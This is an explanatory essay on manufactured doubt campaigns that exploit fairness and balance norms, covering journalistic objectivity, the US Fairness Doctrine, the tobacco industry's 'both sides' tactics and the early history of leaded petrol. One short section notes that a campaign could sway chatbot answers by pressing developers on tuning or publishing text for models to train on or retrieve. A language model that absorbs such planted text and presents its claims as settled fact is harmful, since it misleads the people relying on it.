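# Manufactured doubt campaigns that exploit fairness and balance norms

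## What a balance norm is and how a campaign can use it

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a scientific finding that an interested party deliberately promotes beyond what the evidence warrants. Cigarette makers promoted it about lung cancer, and fossil-fuel interests about global warming. According to *Corporate practices and health*, the commercial reasoning is that regulators have no need to act if the evidence of a product's harm looks ambiguous and experts have reached no consensus. A company can therefore lose the scientific argument and still get what it wants, as long as the question looks unsettled. One easy way to keep it looking unsettled is to ask journalists, schools or officials to treat both sides fairly.

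The request appeals to a balance norm, a rule or habit of giving opposing positions similar space or standing. Journalists follow such a norm more visibly than most people, but they have never agreed on what it requires. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* distinguishes two common meanings of "balanced reporting": presenting every side of a story, and handling information in a detached, neutral way. A campaign for doubt needs reporters to believe that every side must appear.

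Scientific consensus is agreement among most researchers in a field, based on converging evidence. The evidence matters more than the number of researchers who agree. Grimes (2019) insists in *A dangerous balancing act* that science is not a popularity contest and that a student's experiment can refute a Nobel laureate's hypothesis. A large majority deserves weight when its members have reached the same conclusion from many separate lines of evidence.

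False balance is presenting unequally supported positions as if they had equal support. Suppose thirty laboratories test a town's tap water for lead, and twenty-nine find a dangerous level while one finds almost none. The local radio station gives five minutes to a chemist from one of the twenty-nine and five minutes to the chemist from the other laboratory. Neither lies, but a listener who knew nothing about the tests beforehand has heard one chemist on each side, and may well keep drinking the water.

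Nobody at the radio station meant any harm, and the term "false balance" implies nothing about motive. False balance can also occur without a campaign. In September 2025 the US President warned against paracetamol in pregnancy, and *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises coverage that gave equal weight to his warnings and the scientists' rebuttals. A president can get airtime without a campaign to secure it. Manufactured doubt, by contrast, is deliberate. The two combine when somebody with an interest in the water supply predicts what the radio station will do and makes sure that the thirtieth chemist is available.

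### The three steps

The campaign begins by finding or funding dissenters. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the weedkiller manufacturer Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists disputed climate science. They counted 28 tactics, and found that all five groups had recruited reputable people to speak for them.

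A campaign needs only a few dissenting researchers. If each of the 500 researchers in a field independently had a one per cent chance of rejecting a well-supported finding, the chance that at least one would reject it would be over 99 per cent. So a campaign seldom needs to invent a dissenter; it can look for one and pay for their staff, travel and publicity. Grist's *bogus balance in science reporting* quotes an interview in which Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, spoke of "a very small set of people" who questioned the consensus on global warming.

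Next, the campaign uses a fairness rule to claim a slot for these people. Goldberg and Vandenberg list "appealing to journalistic balance" as one way to influence the mass media, and they found this tactic in three of their five cases. In two they also found appeals to equal rights of expression, made without regard to the quality of the evidence.

A campaign can benefit from approaching journalists who don't specialise in the subject. After the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, specialist science writers thought his evidence weak and mostly did not report it. Activists then took the story to general reporters and urged them to cover "both sides". Non-specialists wrote over 80 per cent of the British stories about the vaccine, by Grimes's figures, and uptake fell markedly.

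False balance can also arise outside newspapers. In the legal case over Woodhouse Colliery, a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, supporters of the mine claimed that its effect on the climate would be neutral or even positive. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* treats this as false balance because the claim opened a two-sided debate that the evidence did not justify.

In the last step, the audience hears one guest on each side and infers that experts are divided. But an editor who follows the balance norm strictly will book one guest from each side whether the laboratories split fifteen to fifteen or twenty-nine to one, so listeners can't tell from the format how divided the experts are. They can conclude only that at least one dissenter exists, which is nearly certain in a field of any size. A listener who doesn't know how the editor picks guests may still take the two guests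 for a fair sample of experts. The same inference is reasonable in ordinary life. If a programme has one guest for a new bypass and one against, opinion in the town probably is divided.

Every sentence in such a programme can be true. The thirtieth chemist accurately reports that his samples contained almost no lead, and he is right that more tests would be useful. The presenter says that chemists disagree about the water, and two of them have just done so on air. The programme falsely implies that chemists are about evenly split, but nobody says so, and a fact-checker who goes through the transcript line by line will find nothing to correct. Mentioning that the other twenty-nine chemists disagree with him would correct the false impression, but nobody was obliged to mention it.

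The case therefore fits awkwardly with Goldberg and Vandenberg's definition of manufactured doubt, which requires "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts". The water programme doesn't alter any individual fact. If it misrepresents anything, it misrepresents the proportions. Real campaigns often add plain falsehoods (investigators later exposed Wakefield's work as fraudulent), but the three steps can work without them.

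### Why journalists keep the norm

Despite these problems, the norm has a respectable history and suits politics well. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) traces the ideal of objective news to the agencies of the mid-to-late nineteenth century, which sold bare facts to newspapers and left the papers to add their own comments. Grimes, who criticizes false balance, grants that on matters of opinion it is generally sensible to treat opposing views as equally worthy. Measurements can't settle how much a town should spend on its library, for example. The norm also discourages editors from listening only to views they already share.

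The norm also protects the reporter. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* (the Spanish translation of a 1972 article), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman drew on her observations at a metropolitan daily that sold about 250,000 copies. Reporters there usually had less than a day to learn the background of a story, gather the material and write it up. They worried about deadlines, libel suits and their superiors' anger, so they needed a procedure they could point to afterwards.

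Tuchman's main illustration is a senator who claims that America has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a certain kind of missile. The reporter cannot check the claim before the paper closes, and may never be able to, but he can establish that the senator made it. Tuchman found that journalists treat "X said A" as a fact even when A is false. But printing only the senator's claim invites accusations that the paper favours his party, so the reporter phones the defence secretary, who calls the claim untrue, and prints both statements. He can then say that he has told both sides and left the reader to decide.

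Tuchman calls this a "strategic ritual". She uses "ritual" to mean a routine procedure with little or only tangential relevance to the goal, and "strategy" to mean a tactic for anticipating attack or deflecting criticism. She extends the missile story until five people, including a military chief and the leader of a peace group, have made claims that nobody can verify. Each version appears equally valid, and readers can pick the one they already liked. She doubts that this produces objectivity, even if it protects the reporter.

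The ritual is a reasonable response to having six hours and no missile data, so I would not read her as showing that reporters are cynical. But the norm makes reporters responsive to complaints, and a well-funded party can complain more often, and spend more on it, than the twenty-nine laboratories are likely to.

### The Fairness Doctrine

In American broadcasting, the balance norm gained legal force. Frequencies are limited, so each licence the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants to a radio or television station keeps someone else off the air. A station's owner could use that position to exclude every view but his own. The FCC's 1949 report *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* founded the Fairness Doctrine. It allowed owners to broadcast their own opinions and set out what they owed the public in return.

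Stations had two duties, and *Fairness Doctrine* (Ruane, 2011), a history for the US Congress, gives the commission's later wording of both. A station had to devote a reasonable portion of its time to controversial issues of public importance. It also had to cover those issues fairly, which meant actively making room for "contrasting viewpoints held by responsible elements". The station had to work out what the opposing views were and who could best present them, without waiting for someone to ask. If no sponsor would pay for the time, the station bore the cost.

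The doctrine was separate from the equal-time rule, an election law with which people often confuse it. That rule requires a station that gives time to one candidate for public office to offer equal time to the other qualified candidates, with certain exceptions. The doctrine covered a far wider range of subjects but, according to *The FCC's Fairness Doctrine* (2009), did not require equal time for contrasting views. An opponent of a nuclear plant, for example, could ask only that listeners get a reasonable opportunity to hear his side.

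The 1949 text is more careful than its reputation suggests. The commission refused to set a single formula. A station could turn down a request because the view had already had enough time, or because a better spokesman was available. Opponents could not veto a programme by declining to appear on it. The owner must not "stack the cards" through his choice of speakers, or suppress or distort the basic facts of a controversy. These rules would have allowed the radio station to announce the twenty-nine results before either chemist spoke.

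The problem was enforcement. The FCC attached no test of evidence to the word "responsible" and promised that it could judge a station's efforts without appraising the merits of the issue. Its example was a bill before Congress. If a station had aired only the bill's supporters, the commission could see the unfairness without having an opinion on the bill. That reasoning works for bills, but applied to lead in the water, it means the commission could uphold a complaint about a missing speaker without looking at a single laboratory result. A complaint that a station had given a weak position too much credit would hardly fit the procedure, because somebody would have to weigh the evidence.

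The doctrine also applied outside politics. Ruane lists a nutritionist's advice on diet and health among the broadcasts that the FCC found to raise an issue of public importance. Penalties ranged from an order to grant airtime to the loss of the broadcaster's licence. Parties to both the cigarette and missile defence disputes later invoked the doctrine.

Congress seemed to endorse the doctrine in 1959, when it amended the Communications Act to mention a duty to give "reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". Ten years later the Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. A Pennsylvania station had carried a preacher's attack on the author Fred Cook and refused to give Cook time to reply. The Court reasoned that because frequencies are scarce, the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters.

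By the time of its *Fairness Report* (1985), the FCC had changed its mind and held that the public had plenty of other outlets and that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. One station in Southern California had spent money on a series about religious cults, then dropped it because it feared the cost of a fairness challenge. Much of this evidence came from broadcasters, who had good reason to want the rule gone, so it should be treated with some caution. But the mechanism is plausible, because the FCC mostly enforced the duty to air contrasting views and rarely the duty to cover important issues, so a station had little to fear from ignoring a subject. Anyone facing unwelcome evidence could therefore benefit from threatening a complaint, whether the station gave them airtime or dropped the story.

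The FCC left the fairness doctrine in place in 1985 because it was unsure whether Congress had written it into law. A federal appeals court ruled in 1986 that Congress had not, and in 1987 the FCC declined to enforce the doctrine against a television station in Syracuse, New York, saying it violated the First Amendment. The unenforced rule remained in the regulations until August 2011, according to the history site Brewminate. The doctrine had never applied to newspapers, and their reporters kept calling the other side for comment.

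### Language models

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers questions without an editor whom a campaigner could telephone. Its treatment of a dispute depends on its training and on any documents it looks up. Developers first train the model to predict how text continues, using a vast body of writing called the training text, which makes it easy for the model to reproduce claims and phrasings that are common there. They then tune the model with sample answers, ratings and written guidelines to make some kinds of answer more likely. At this stage they can build in a balance norm, for instance by favouring answers that present both sides. Many chatbots also use retrieval, a lookup of web pages or documents while the model answers, so a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. A campaign that wants its position included in answers can therefore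 press the developer to change the tuning, or publish text for the model to train on or retrieve.

### Dissenters who mean it

Honest dissenters also ask for a hearing, in much the same words. Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the strongest signs of manufactured doubt are the five tactics common to all their cases: recruiting reputable supporters, attacking the design of studies, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic language and influencing government. But they drew the list from five groups selected for the damage those groups had done, and included no honest controversies for comparison. Honest scientists also often attack each other's study designs and look for eminent colleagues to support them.

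Funding is a better clue, but it isn't conclusive, because a paid chemist can be right. The thirtieth laboratory may even have had the only working instrument, and the calibration records would show whether it did. Its chemist's request to come on the radio isn't evidence either way.

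## Tobacco: the demand that reporters tell both sides

The American cigarette makers' campaign left an unusually full record. Lawsuits and whistleblowers made the companies' internal papers public, and John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, gave his own files to the Wisconsin Historical Society. The medical historian Allan Brandt drew on both in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, his testimony as the government's expert witness against Philip Morris and other companies. His judgements are those of a witness for one side, but he quotes the documents at length.

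Lung cancer killed almost nobody in 1900. By 1935 it was killing an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and a decade later nearly three times as many. Between 1900 and 1950, yearly cigarette consumption rose from about 49 per person to more than 3,000. Doctors had other explanations for the rise in deaths, including better diagnosis, longer lives, cars and asphalt. Surgeons had noticed that nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked, but they saw only the sick, and would also need to know how many similar people without cancer smoked.

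In 1950 several teams reported interviews comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of people of similar age and background who didn't have the disease. Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily and doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, collected 684 cases in American hospitals. In Britain Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill hid the diagnosis from their interviewers so that they couldn't press the cancer patients harder about cigarettes. Both teams concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. By 1952 Doll and Hill had nearly 1,500 cases. In December 1953 Wynder reported that he had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and that 58 per cent of them had developed tumours.

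Some room for doubt remained in 1953. The first large studies to follow smokers and non-smokers forward in time reported only in 1954, and Brandt himself puts the consensus in the mid-1950s. But in September 1953 Joseph Garland, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that the association was already strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense. That February, Claude Teague, a research scientist at R. J. Reynolds, had surveyed the literature for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

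### The meetings at the Plaza Hotel

The heads of every major cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. They had avoided meeting like this since a price-fixing conviction in 1939. PBS's *A Council of War*, which dates the meeting a day later, quotes two Hill and Knowlton memos from that month. The first records that the executives wanted a wholly pro-cigarette campaign. In the second, dated 24 December, the firm called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing would stop people from taking an interest in their health.

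The executives wanted a Committee for Public Information. Hill thought that simply calling the harm unproven would look self-interested, and proposed that the industry pay for research instead, so they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports his reasoning that a demand for more science would publicize a controversy and make the health effects look unsettled. The committee could do this before it funded any experiments, because starting research into whether cigarettes were harmful implied that nobody yet knew. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes Brandt's later book, which also says the offer of research "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed".

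Another of the firm's early papers said there was "only one problem", which was how to establish confidence during what might be a long period of scientific doubt. Neither a recital of arguments in favour of cigarettes nor a "careful balancing" of the arguments for and against would cure a smoker's fear, it said. The firm evidently wanted smokers to feel reassured while the question stayed open, and didn't expect them to weigh the two cases and find them equal. Two-sided news stories would help to keep the question open.

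### The Frank Statement and the research committee

The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. Hill and Knowlton's executives wrote it. *TIRC Announced*, which draws on papers from a Florida lawsuit, puts the intended audience at 43 million Americans. The companies began by describing the mouse experiments as support for "a theory" that had received wide publicity. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They pledged money for research into all phases of tobacco use and health.

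Trinity College's *Fake News* describes how the tobacco industry's writers changed one draft's descriptions of cancer researchers and sceptics. They reduced the researchers' "unquestioned professional standing" to "professional standing" and made the sceptics "eminent doctors and researchers". Because the industry expected to find only a handful of sceptics, the draft called them "many" and gave no number.

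Brandt describes a committee that Hill and Knowlton largely controlled. Its executive director came from the firm and had no scientific training, its first chairman was the retired president of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, and industry lawyers oversaw its work. The committee was succeeded by the Council for Tobacco Research, and PBS puts their combined spending over four decades at tens of millions of dollars. Brandt says the research dealt mainly with the basic mechanisms of cancer and so had little to do with whether cigarettes caused it.

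Some historians regard the committee as more than a front. In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues judged that its review of the published studies of tobacco and health between 1954 and 1964 was reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased. If they are right, the committee's public statements are harder to excuse, because people who had read the studies fairly would have known how consistently the results pointed to harm.

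### Supplying the other side

The committee chose Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist and former head of the American Cancer Society, as its scientific director. Under him it produced a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. The Parrot and the Igloo Notes' *A Scientific Gymnastic Feat*, a collection of extracts from historians and newspapers, reports that 176,800 doctors received the booklet and another 15,000 copies went to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. Hill and Knowlton also helped the writer Donald Cooley with an article, "Smoke Without Fear," and sent out more than 350,000 reprints.

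Whenever the committee issued a press release, Hill and Knowlton's staff also contacted journalists and editors personally. *Mechanisms of influence* (Vittiglia and Greenhalgh, 2019) lists the messages they tried to convey: that the industry understood its public responsibilities and would investigate every relevant question, that statistical studies called for scepticism, and that journalists could consult a long list of independent sceptics "to ensure balance". Tuchman's reporters needed just such a list on deadline. The firm also gathered news of forthcoming research so that the committee could attack a study as soon as it appeared, and occasionally before.

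On 13 July 1957, for example, the *New York Times* reported an announcement by Leroy Burney, the Surgeon General, that a study group had appraised eighteen independent studies and found lung cancer much more frequent among cigarette smokers. The paper sought a response from Little, who called for more research into air pollution and other factors. The headline was "Differ on Effects of Heavy Smoking". Brandt knew of no substantial study from that decade that contradicted the findings of the eighteen studies.

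Little was right that more research was needed, and the study group agreed. But the group also considered the causal link established beyond reasonable doubt and the evidence adequate for public health measures. In his reply, Little mentioned the unanswered questions but didn't say how much was already settled.

Some journalists came to trust Little. Waldemar Kaempffert, the science writer of the *New York Times*, conceded in August 1954 that many would doubt the impartiality of experts paid by the industry, but assured readers that a geneticist like Little had "the courage to face facts". On 7 June 1955, CBS broadcast "Cigarettes and Lung Cancer", presented by Edward R. Murrow, one of the country's most respected reporters. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*, argue that the industry manufactured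 a "debate" and convinced the mass media that responsible journalists were obliged to present it.

In 1958 the tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Institute to lobby and to deal with the press. *The Smoking and Health Issue in Newspapers* (Swisher and Reese, 1992) describes how the institute used reporters' habits by advertising a toll-free number in journalism trade magazines that reporters could call for "the other side", and by writing indignant letters to newspapers that ran a smoking story without asking for its rebuttal.

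The institute could also turn an uncontroversial event into a dispute. Every November the American Cancer Society encouraged smokers to quit for a day in the Great American Smokeout, and reporters wrote friendly pieces about children releasing balloons. Two days before the 1987 Smokeout, the institute bought full-page advertisements in seven newspapers, offering to test the air in the society's offices. Reporters who covered the offer alongside the Smokeout gave the two organisations roughly equal prominence.

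Swisher and Reese suspected that newspapers in tobacco-growing states would be easier to influence. In 1990, papers in those states mentioned the Tobacco Institute in 227 stories, compared with 131 in papers of similar circulation elsewhere. But papers in both regions ran much the same wire copy, and the researchers thought shared news routines had evened out the coverage. Their figures are less useful for establishing how often stories included the institute's rebuttal. Only 30 of the more than 4,000 stories that mentioned the American Cancer Society also mentioned the institute, but many of the others, such as obituaries, may have had nothing to do with smoking. The count therefore doesn't refute the claim that rebuttals were routine, but the evidence that the two sides got equal prominence consists of quoted examples.

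Companies made similar requests of expert panels. When the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, was preparing a report on tobacco products for the government, Philip Morris stressed the importance of involving all stakeholders. The panel invited Philip Morris and other companies to contribute. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, this cast the industry and the "health establishment" as two legitimate sides in need of a mediator.

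### Fisher and Berkson

The tobacco industry could cite eminent statisticians, who were the best critics of the evidence against smoking. Joseph Berkson, who ran the statistics unit at the Mayo Clinic, worried that hospital patients and volunteers were unrepresentative, and found it suspicious that smoking appeared to cause so many diseases at once. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, proposed that some inborn constitution might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. These objections were reasonable at first, because researchers could not ethically settle the matter by assigning people at random to smoke.

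Doll and Hill answered them by asking how an inborn constitution could explain a disease that had become common within fifty years. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, and five colleagues added an argument from the size of the effect. Suppose smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers because of a gene, and cigarettes have no effect. Even if every smoker carried the gene and no non-smoker did, the gene would have to multiply a carrier's risk at least tenfold. It would also have to be at least ten times as common among smokers. If it were only three times as common, smokers could get lung cancer at most three times as often, however dangerous the gene. Cornfield's group wrote that nobody had found or even suggested such an agent.

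Fisher and Berkson kept repeating their objections, the industry kept publicising them, and both men eventually became paid industry consultants. Cornfield's argument very nearly refutes Fisher's hypothesis, but people who read the hypothesis without Cornfield's reply could not have known that.

### Doubt as a product

By the late 1960s people in the industry were writing openly about doubt. In 1968, according to ColdType (2017), a Hill and Knowlton executive advised an industry magazine that its most important stories were those that cast doubt on smoking as a cause of disease. The next year somebody at Brown and Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product", and recommended it as the best way to compete with the body of fact. In a 1972 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described the policy as "creating doubt about the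 health charge without actually denying it".

These memos are better evidence of intent than anything from 1953, when an executive might still have half believed that the case was open. By 1969 that was much harder to believe, because in January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General had unanimously named cigarettes as a major cause of lung cancer. The industry had approved the committee's members, as *Life* pointed out in an article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

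### The Fairness Doctrine turns on the industry

For thirteen years the cigarette makers had maintained that smoking and health was a controversy. Under the Fairness Doctrine, broadcasters had legal duties when they covered a controversy. In 1966 Action on Smoking and Health, a group associated with the lawyer John Banzhaf, asked a New York television station for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station refused, and the group complained to the FCC. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*, the commission declared cigarette advertising controversial in 1967, so stations that carried it also had to carry the other side, free if necessary. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968).

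The commission set no fixed ratio, but stations commonly ran about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. Such messages had previously been rare and usually aired outside prime time. Between 1967 and 1971, stations donated nearly $200 million worth of airtime to anti-smoking messages.

Cigarette consumption fell at once. The institute cites an estimate that the messages reduced consumption by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while the companies' commercials raised it by 95. By that estimate, the messages had more than five times the effect of the commercials with about a third as many spots. The exact numbers warrant some caution because they depend on separating the messages' effect from that of everything else that followed the 1964 report. But consumption rose again once the messages became scarce, which supports the estimate.

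Anti-smoking advertisements became scarce because Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Health officials welcomed the ban, but without cigarette commercials, stations no longer had to give airtime for replies. The companies spent more on billboards, magazines and sports sponsorship, and health groups couldn't afford to do the same. The United States had no systematic national anti-smoking advertising again until 2000.

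A balance norm shifts attention to whichever party has less of it, whether or not that party is right. The demand for both sides had therefore helped the tobacco industry in the news, where the evidence favoured the health researchers and a second side gave the companies extra space. It had hurt the industry in the commercial breaks, where the companies had almost all the time and a second side gave their critics more.

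### United States v. Philip Morris

In his testimony for the government, Brandt compared the companies' public assurances with their laboratory reports. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a scientist at R. J. Reynolds, isolated a highly carcinogenic compound from the smoke of standard Camel cigarettes. By 1959 he had counted eight compounds in smoke that caused skin cancer in mice. Throughout these years the research committee, to which Reynolds belonged, told the public that nobody had proved a link between smoking and cancer.

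In tobacco trials, the companies have defended themselves with their own historians, who testify that Americans received frequent warnings that cigarettes were deadly and addictive. This claim has some support. *Reader's Digest*, for example, published "Cancer by the Carton" in the early 1950s. Critics object that these historians ignored the industry's internal records and so could hardly judge what the industry was doing. The warnings also often appeared with a rebuttal, so a smoker who read Burney and Little in the same column had a reason to treat the warning as one man's opinion.

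Judge Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006 and ordered them to publish corrective statements. A 1998 settlement had already dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Centre for Indoor Air Research. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that Kessler's ruling barred the American companies from recreating these organizations in form or function.

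### How much the campaign delayed action

Consumption fell to 3,344 cigarettes per adult in 1954, after the mouse experiments, and then climbed to 4,025 in 1961. In 1962, Hill and Knowlton told its staff that the industry had weathered the health attacks. But the firm was a poor judge of its own results, and addiction is a simpler explanation for the recovery. When the firm interviewed the companies' research directors in 1953, one of them said it was "fortunate for us that cigarettes are a habit they can't break", according to the Center for Public Integrity. If he was right, many smokers would have kept smoking without any booklet.

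Whether people smoked evidently depended on what they heard as well as on habit. Many doctors who followed the research gave up smoking, and so did other Americans when anti-smoking messages came on television. But those messages were advertisements repeated for years, often in prime time, and removing Little's paragraph from a newspaper story would probably have had a smaller effect on its readers.

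Editors had motives besides fairness. Vittiglia and Greenhalgh cite research on passive smoking showing that newspapers and magazines that took tobacco advertising ran a higher proportion of articles calling the science controversial. Many media companies refused anti-smoking advertisements because they depended on tobacco money. When such a paper printed the industry's reply, it's hard to say how much the decision was due to the balance norm and how much to advertising revenue.

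Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that manufactured uncertainty undercut public health efforts and regulation. Cornfield's group made a similar point in 1959, but also pointed to addiction. They wrote that people would generally have regarded the same evidence as beyond dispute if it had concerned a new product, without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion". We cannot test how much the persuasion mattered apart from the addiction. The case for blaming the campaign is strongest for 1954 to 1964, when the scientific evidence was already strong but official action lagged, and when "not proved" was the industry's main public argument.

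In later decades, lobbying could achieve a great deal even where officials accepted the science. In 1985 Minnesota began an anti-smoking programme funded by a cigarette tax. The Tobacco Institute disputed some of the research behind the programme, but it planned to shift the argument from health to economics and government intrusion, where it thought its case was more credible. According to the National Cancer Institute, the industry's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $63,000 a year in the early 1980s to about $230,000 a year between 1987 and 1992. The legislature cut the programme's budget, and in 1993 the governor abolished its media campaign, citing a fiscal crisis. Tobacco consumption per head had fallen by 26 per cent while the programme ran. Over the next four years it rose by 3.1 per cent in Minnesota but fell nationally.

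## Leaded petrol: control of the research and of the expert panels

The makers of leaded petrol fit the equal-time pattern badly, because they seldom asked for space in the news. They mostly wanted no coverage, whereas the cigarette companies, thirty years later, wanted reporters to carry both sides. The leaded petrol makers argued that critics must prove harm before anyone restricted the product, paid for nearly all the research that might have proved it, and wanted a place on the panels that judged the results.

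### Knock and the refinery deaths

A petrol engine wastes less fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of petrol and air more before the spark lights it. Charles Kettering's research team, which worked on the problem from about 1914, could not raise the compression far because the mixture began to burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal, causing a knock that could damage the engine. Adding a little iodine to the fuel stopped the knock, and so did adding tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* describes a test of tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921, when an engine at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, immediately ran more quietly and gave more power. One part in about 1,300 parts of petrol was enough, and much of the lead left the engine in the exhaust.

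Lead was not the only way to prevent engine knock. Kettering himself said in 1925 that alcohols allowed high compression without knock, and *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses industry executives of falsely claiming that no alternative existed.

Late in 1922 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered how leaded petrol would affect public health. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the lead additive's effect on engines with his co-workers, replied that they had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He still expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

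General Motors realised that people would distrust a private study, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, described how the terms became stricter. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". Two months later, a contract with the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled, also required "approval". The company asked the bureau not to give progress reports to the press, and bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a newspaper obtained one. Tobacco's research committee, by contrast, advertised its plans in hundreds of newspapers on its first day.

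The secrecy failed in October 1924. Within five days, five of the 49 men who processed tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's works in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas" day after day. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, in which it described the danger from lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote".

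The dead men had worked with the concentrated fluid, so their deaths didn't show whether exhaust was dangerous. But the public was now asking about exhaust too, and a study financed by the seller could not reassure them. Cecil Drinker of Harvard called the bureau's report inadequate, and his colleague Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning, wanted a public body "beyond suspicion" to investigate. In April 1925 Cumming announced a conference.

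### The conference of May 1925

The conference met in Washington for one day, 20 May. The company had suspended sales two weeks earlier, and Cumming told the meeting that no federal law allowed him to ban the fuel. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists delegates from the car, oil and chemical companies, the unions, universities, and city and state health departments.

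Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further. He said that only proof of harm, not fear of it, could justify giving it up. A navy commander reported flying for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing over his face and feeling no ill effects.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, responded by estimating how much lead people would breathe in from traffic. He and a colleague had already measured the carbon monoxide in city streets, and he could calculate how much lead a car would emit with each litre of that gas. He concluded that a man who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead daily. By one toxicologist's estimate, a milligram a day would almost certainly poison him in time. Henderson acknowledged that his figure was on the high side because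 some lead would stick in the silencer. But lead accumulates in the bones, and painters and printers who already carried some might need only a little more to fall ill.

Hamilton said that an employer could supervise a factory, but asked who was going to control the whole country. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would release 50,000 tons of lead a year, and thought somebody should first prove that this was harmless. The American Federation of Labor wanted the fuel off the market until this was proved.

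Other health officials thought a ban was premature. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the big cities' statistics that justified one. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department reported that the state's cities had found no cases. Rosner and Markowitz later discovered that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl. Before the conference he had written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that supported claims of "complete safety".

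Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, described a failed experiment. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated for comparison. When he killed a few from each group, all of them contained about the same amount of lead, which made the comparison useless. He blamed dust from returned cans of the additive, which the company had stored at the other end of the room. Kehoe argued that the dust came from concentrated fluid and that motorists would never encounter anything like it. Henderson thought the contamination illustrated what happens wherever people leave lead lying about.

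At the end of the day's conference, New York State's health commissioner proposed that a committee study the fuel and that sales stop until it had reported. Ethyl's representatives had no plans to resume sales, but they objected to being told to stop. One of them said it would be "very unfair to us" to force the company to do what it would do voluntarily. The conference gave way and merely endorsed the company's decision to suspend sales as wise. It did ask that the investigation be funded only with public money.

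### The committee of seven

Cumming appointed seven scientists and doctors, including David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, who had criticised the Bureau of Mines study. They had about seven months. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) covered 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages had used leaded petrol since 1923. Of the examiners, only the doctor who took each man's work history knew who had been near the fuel. The examiners measured the lead in the men's faeces, and the table gives the percentage of each group above two levels, in milligrams per gram of ash.

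| Group | Men | Over 0.1 mg | Over 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 35% | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 34% | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 47% | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 71% | 15% |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | 98% | 83% |

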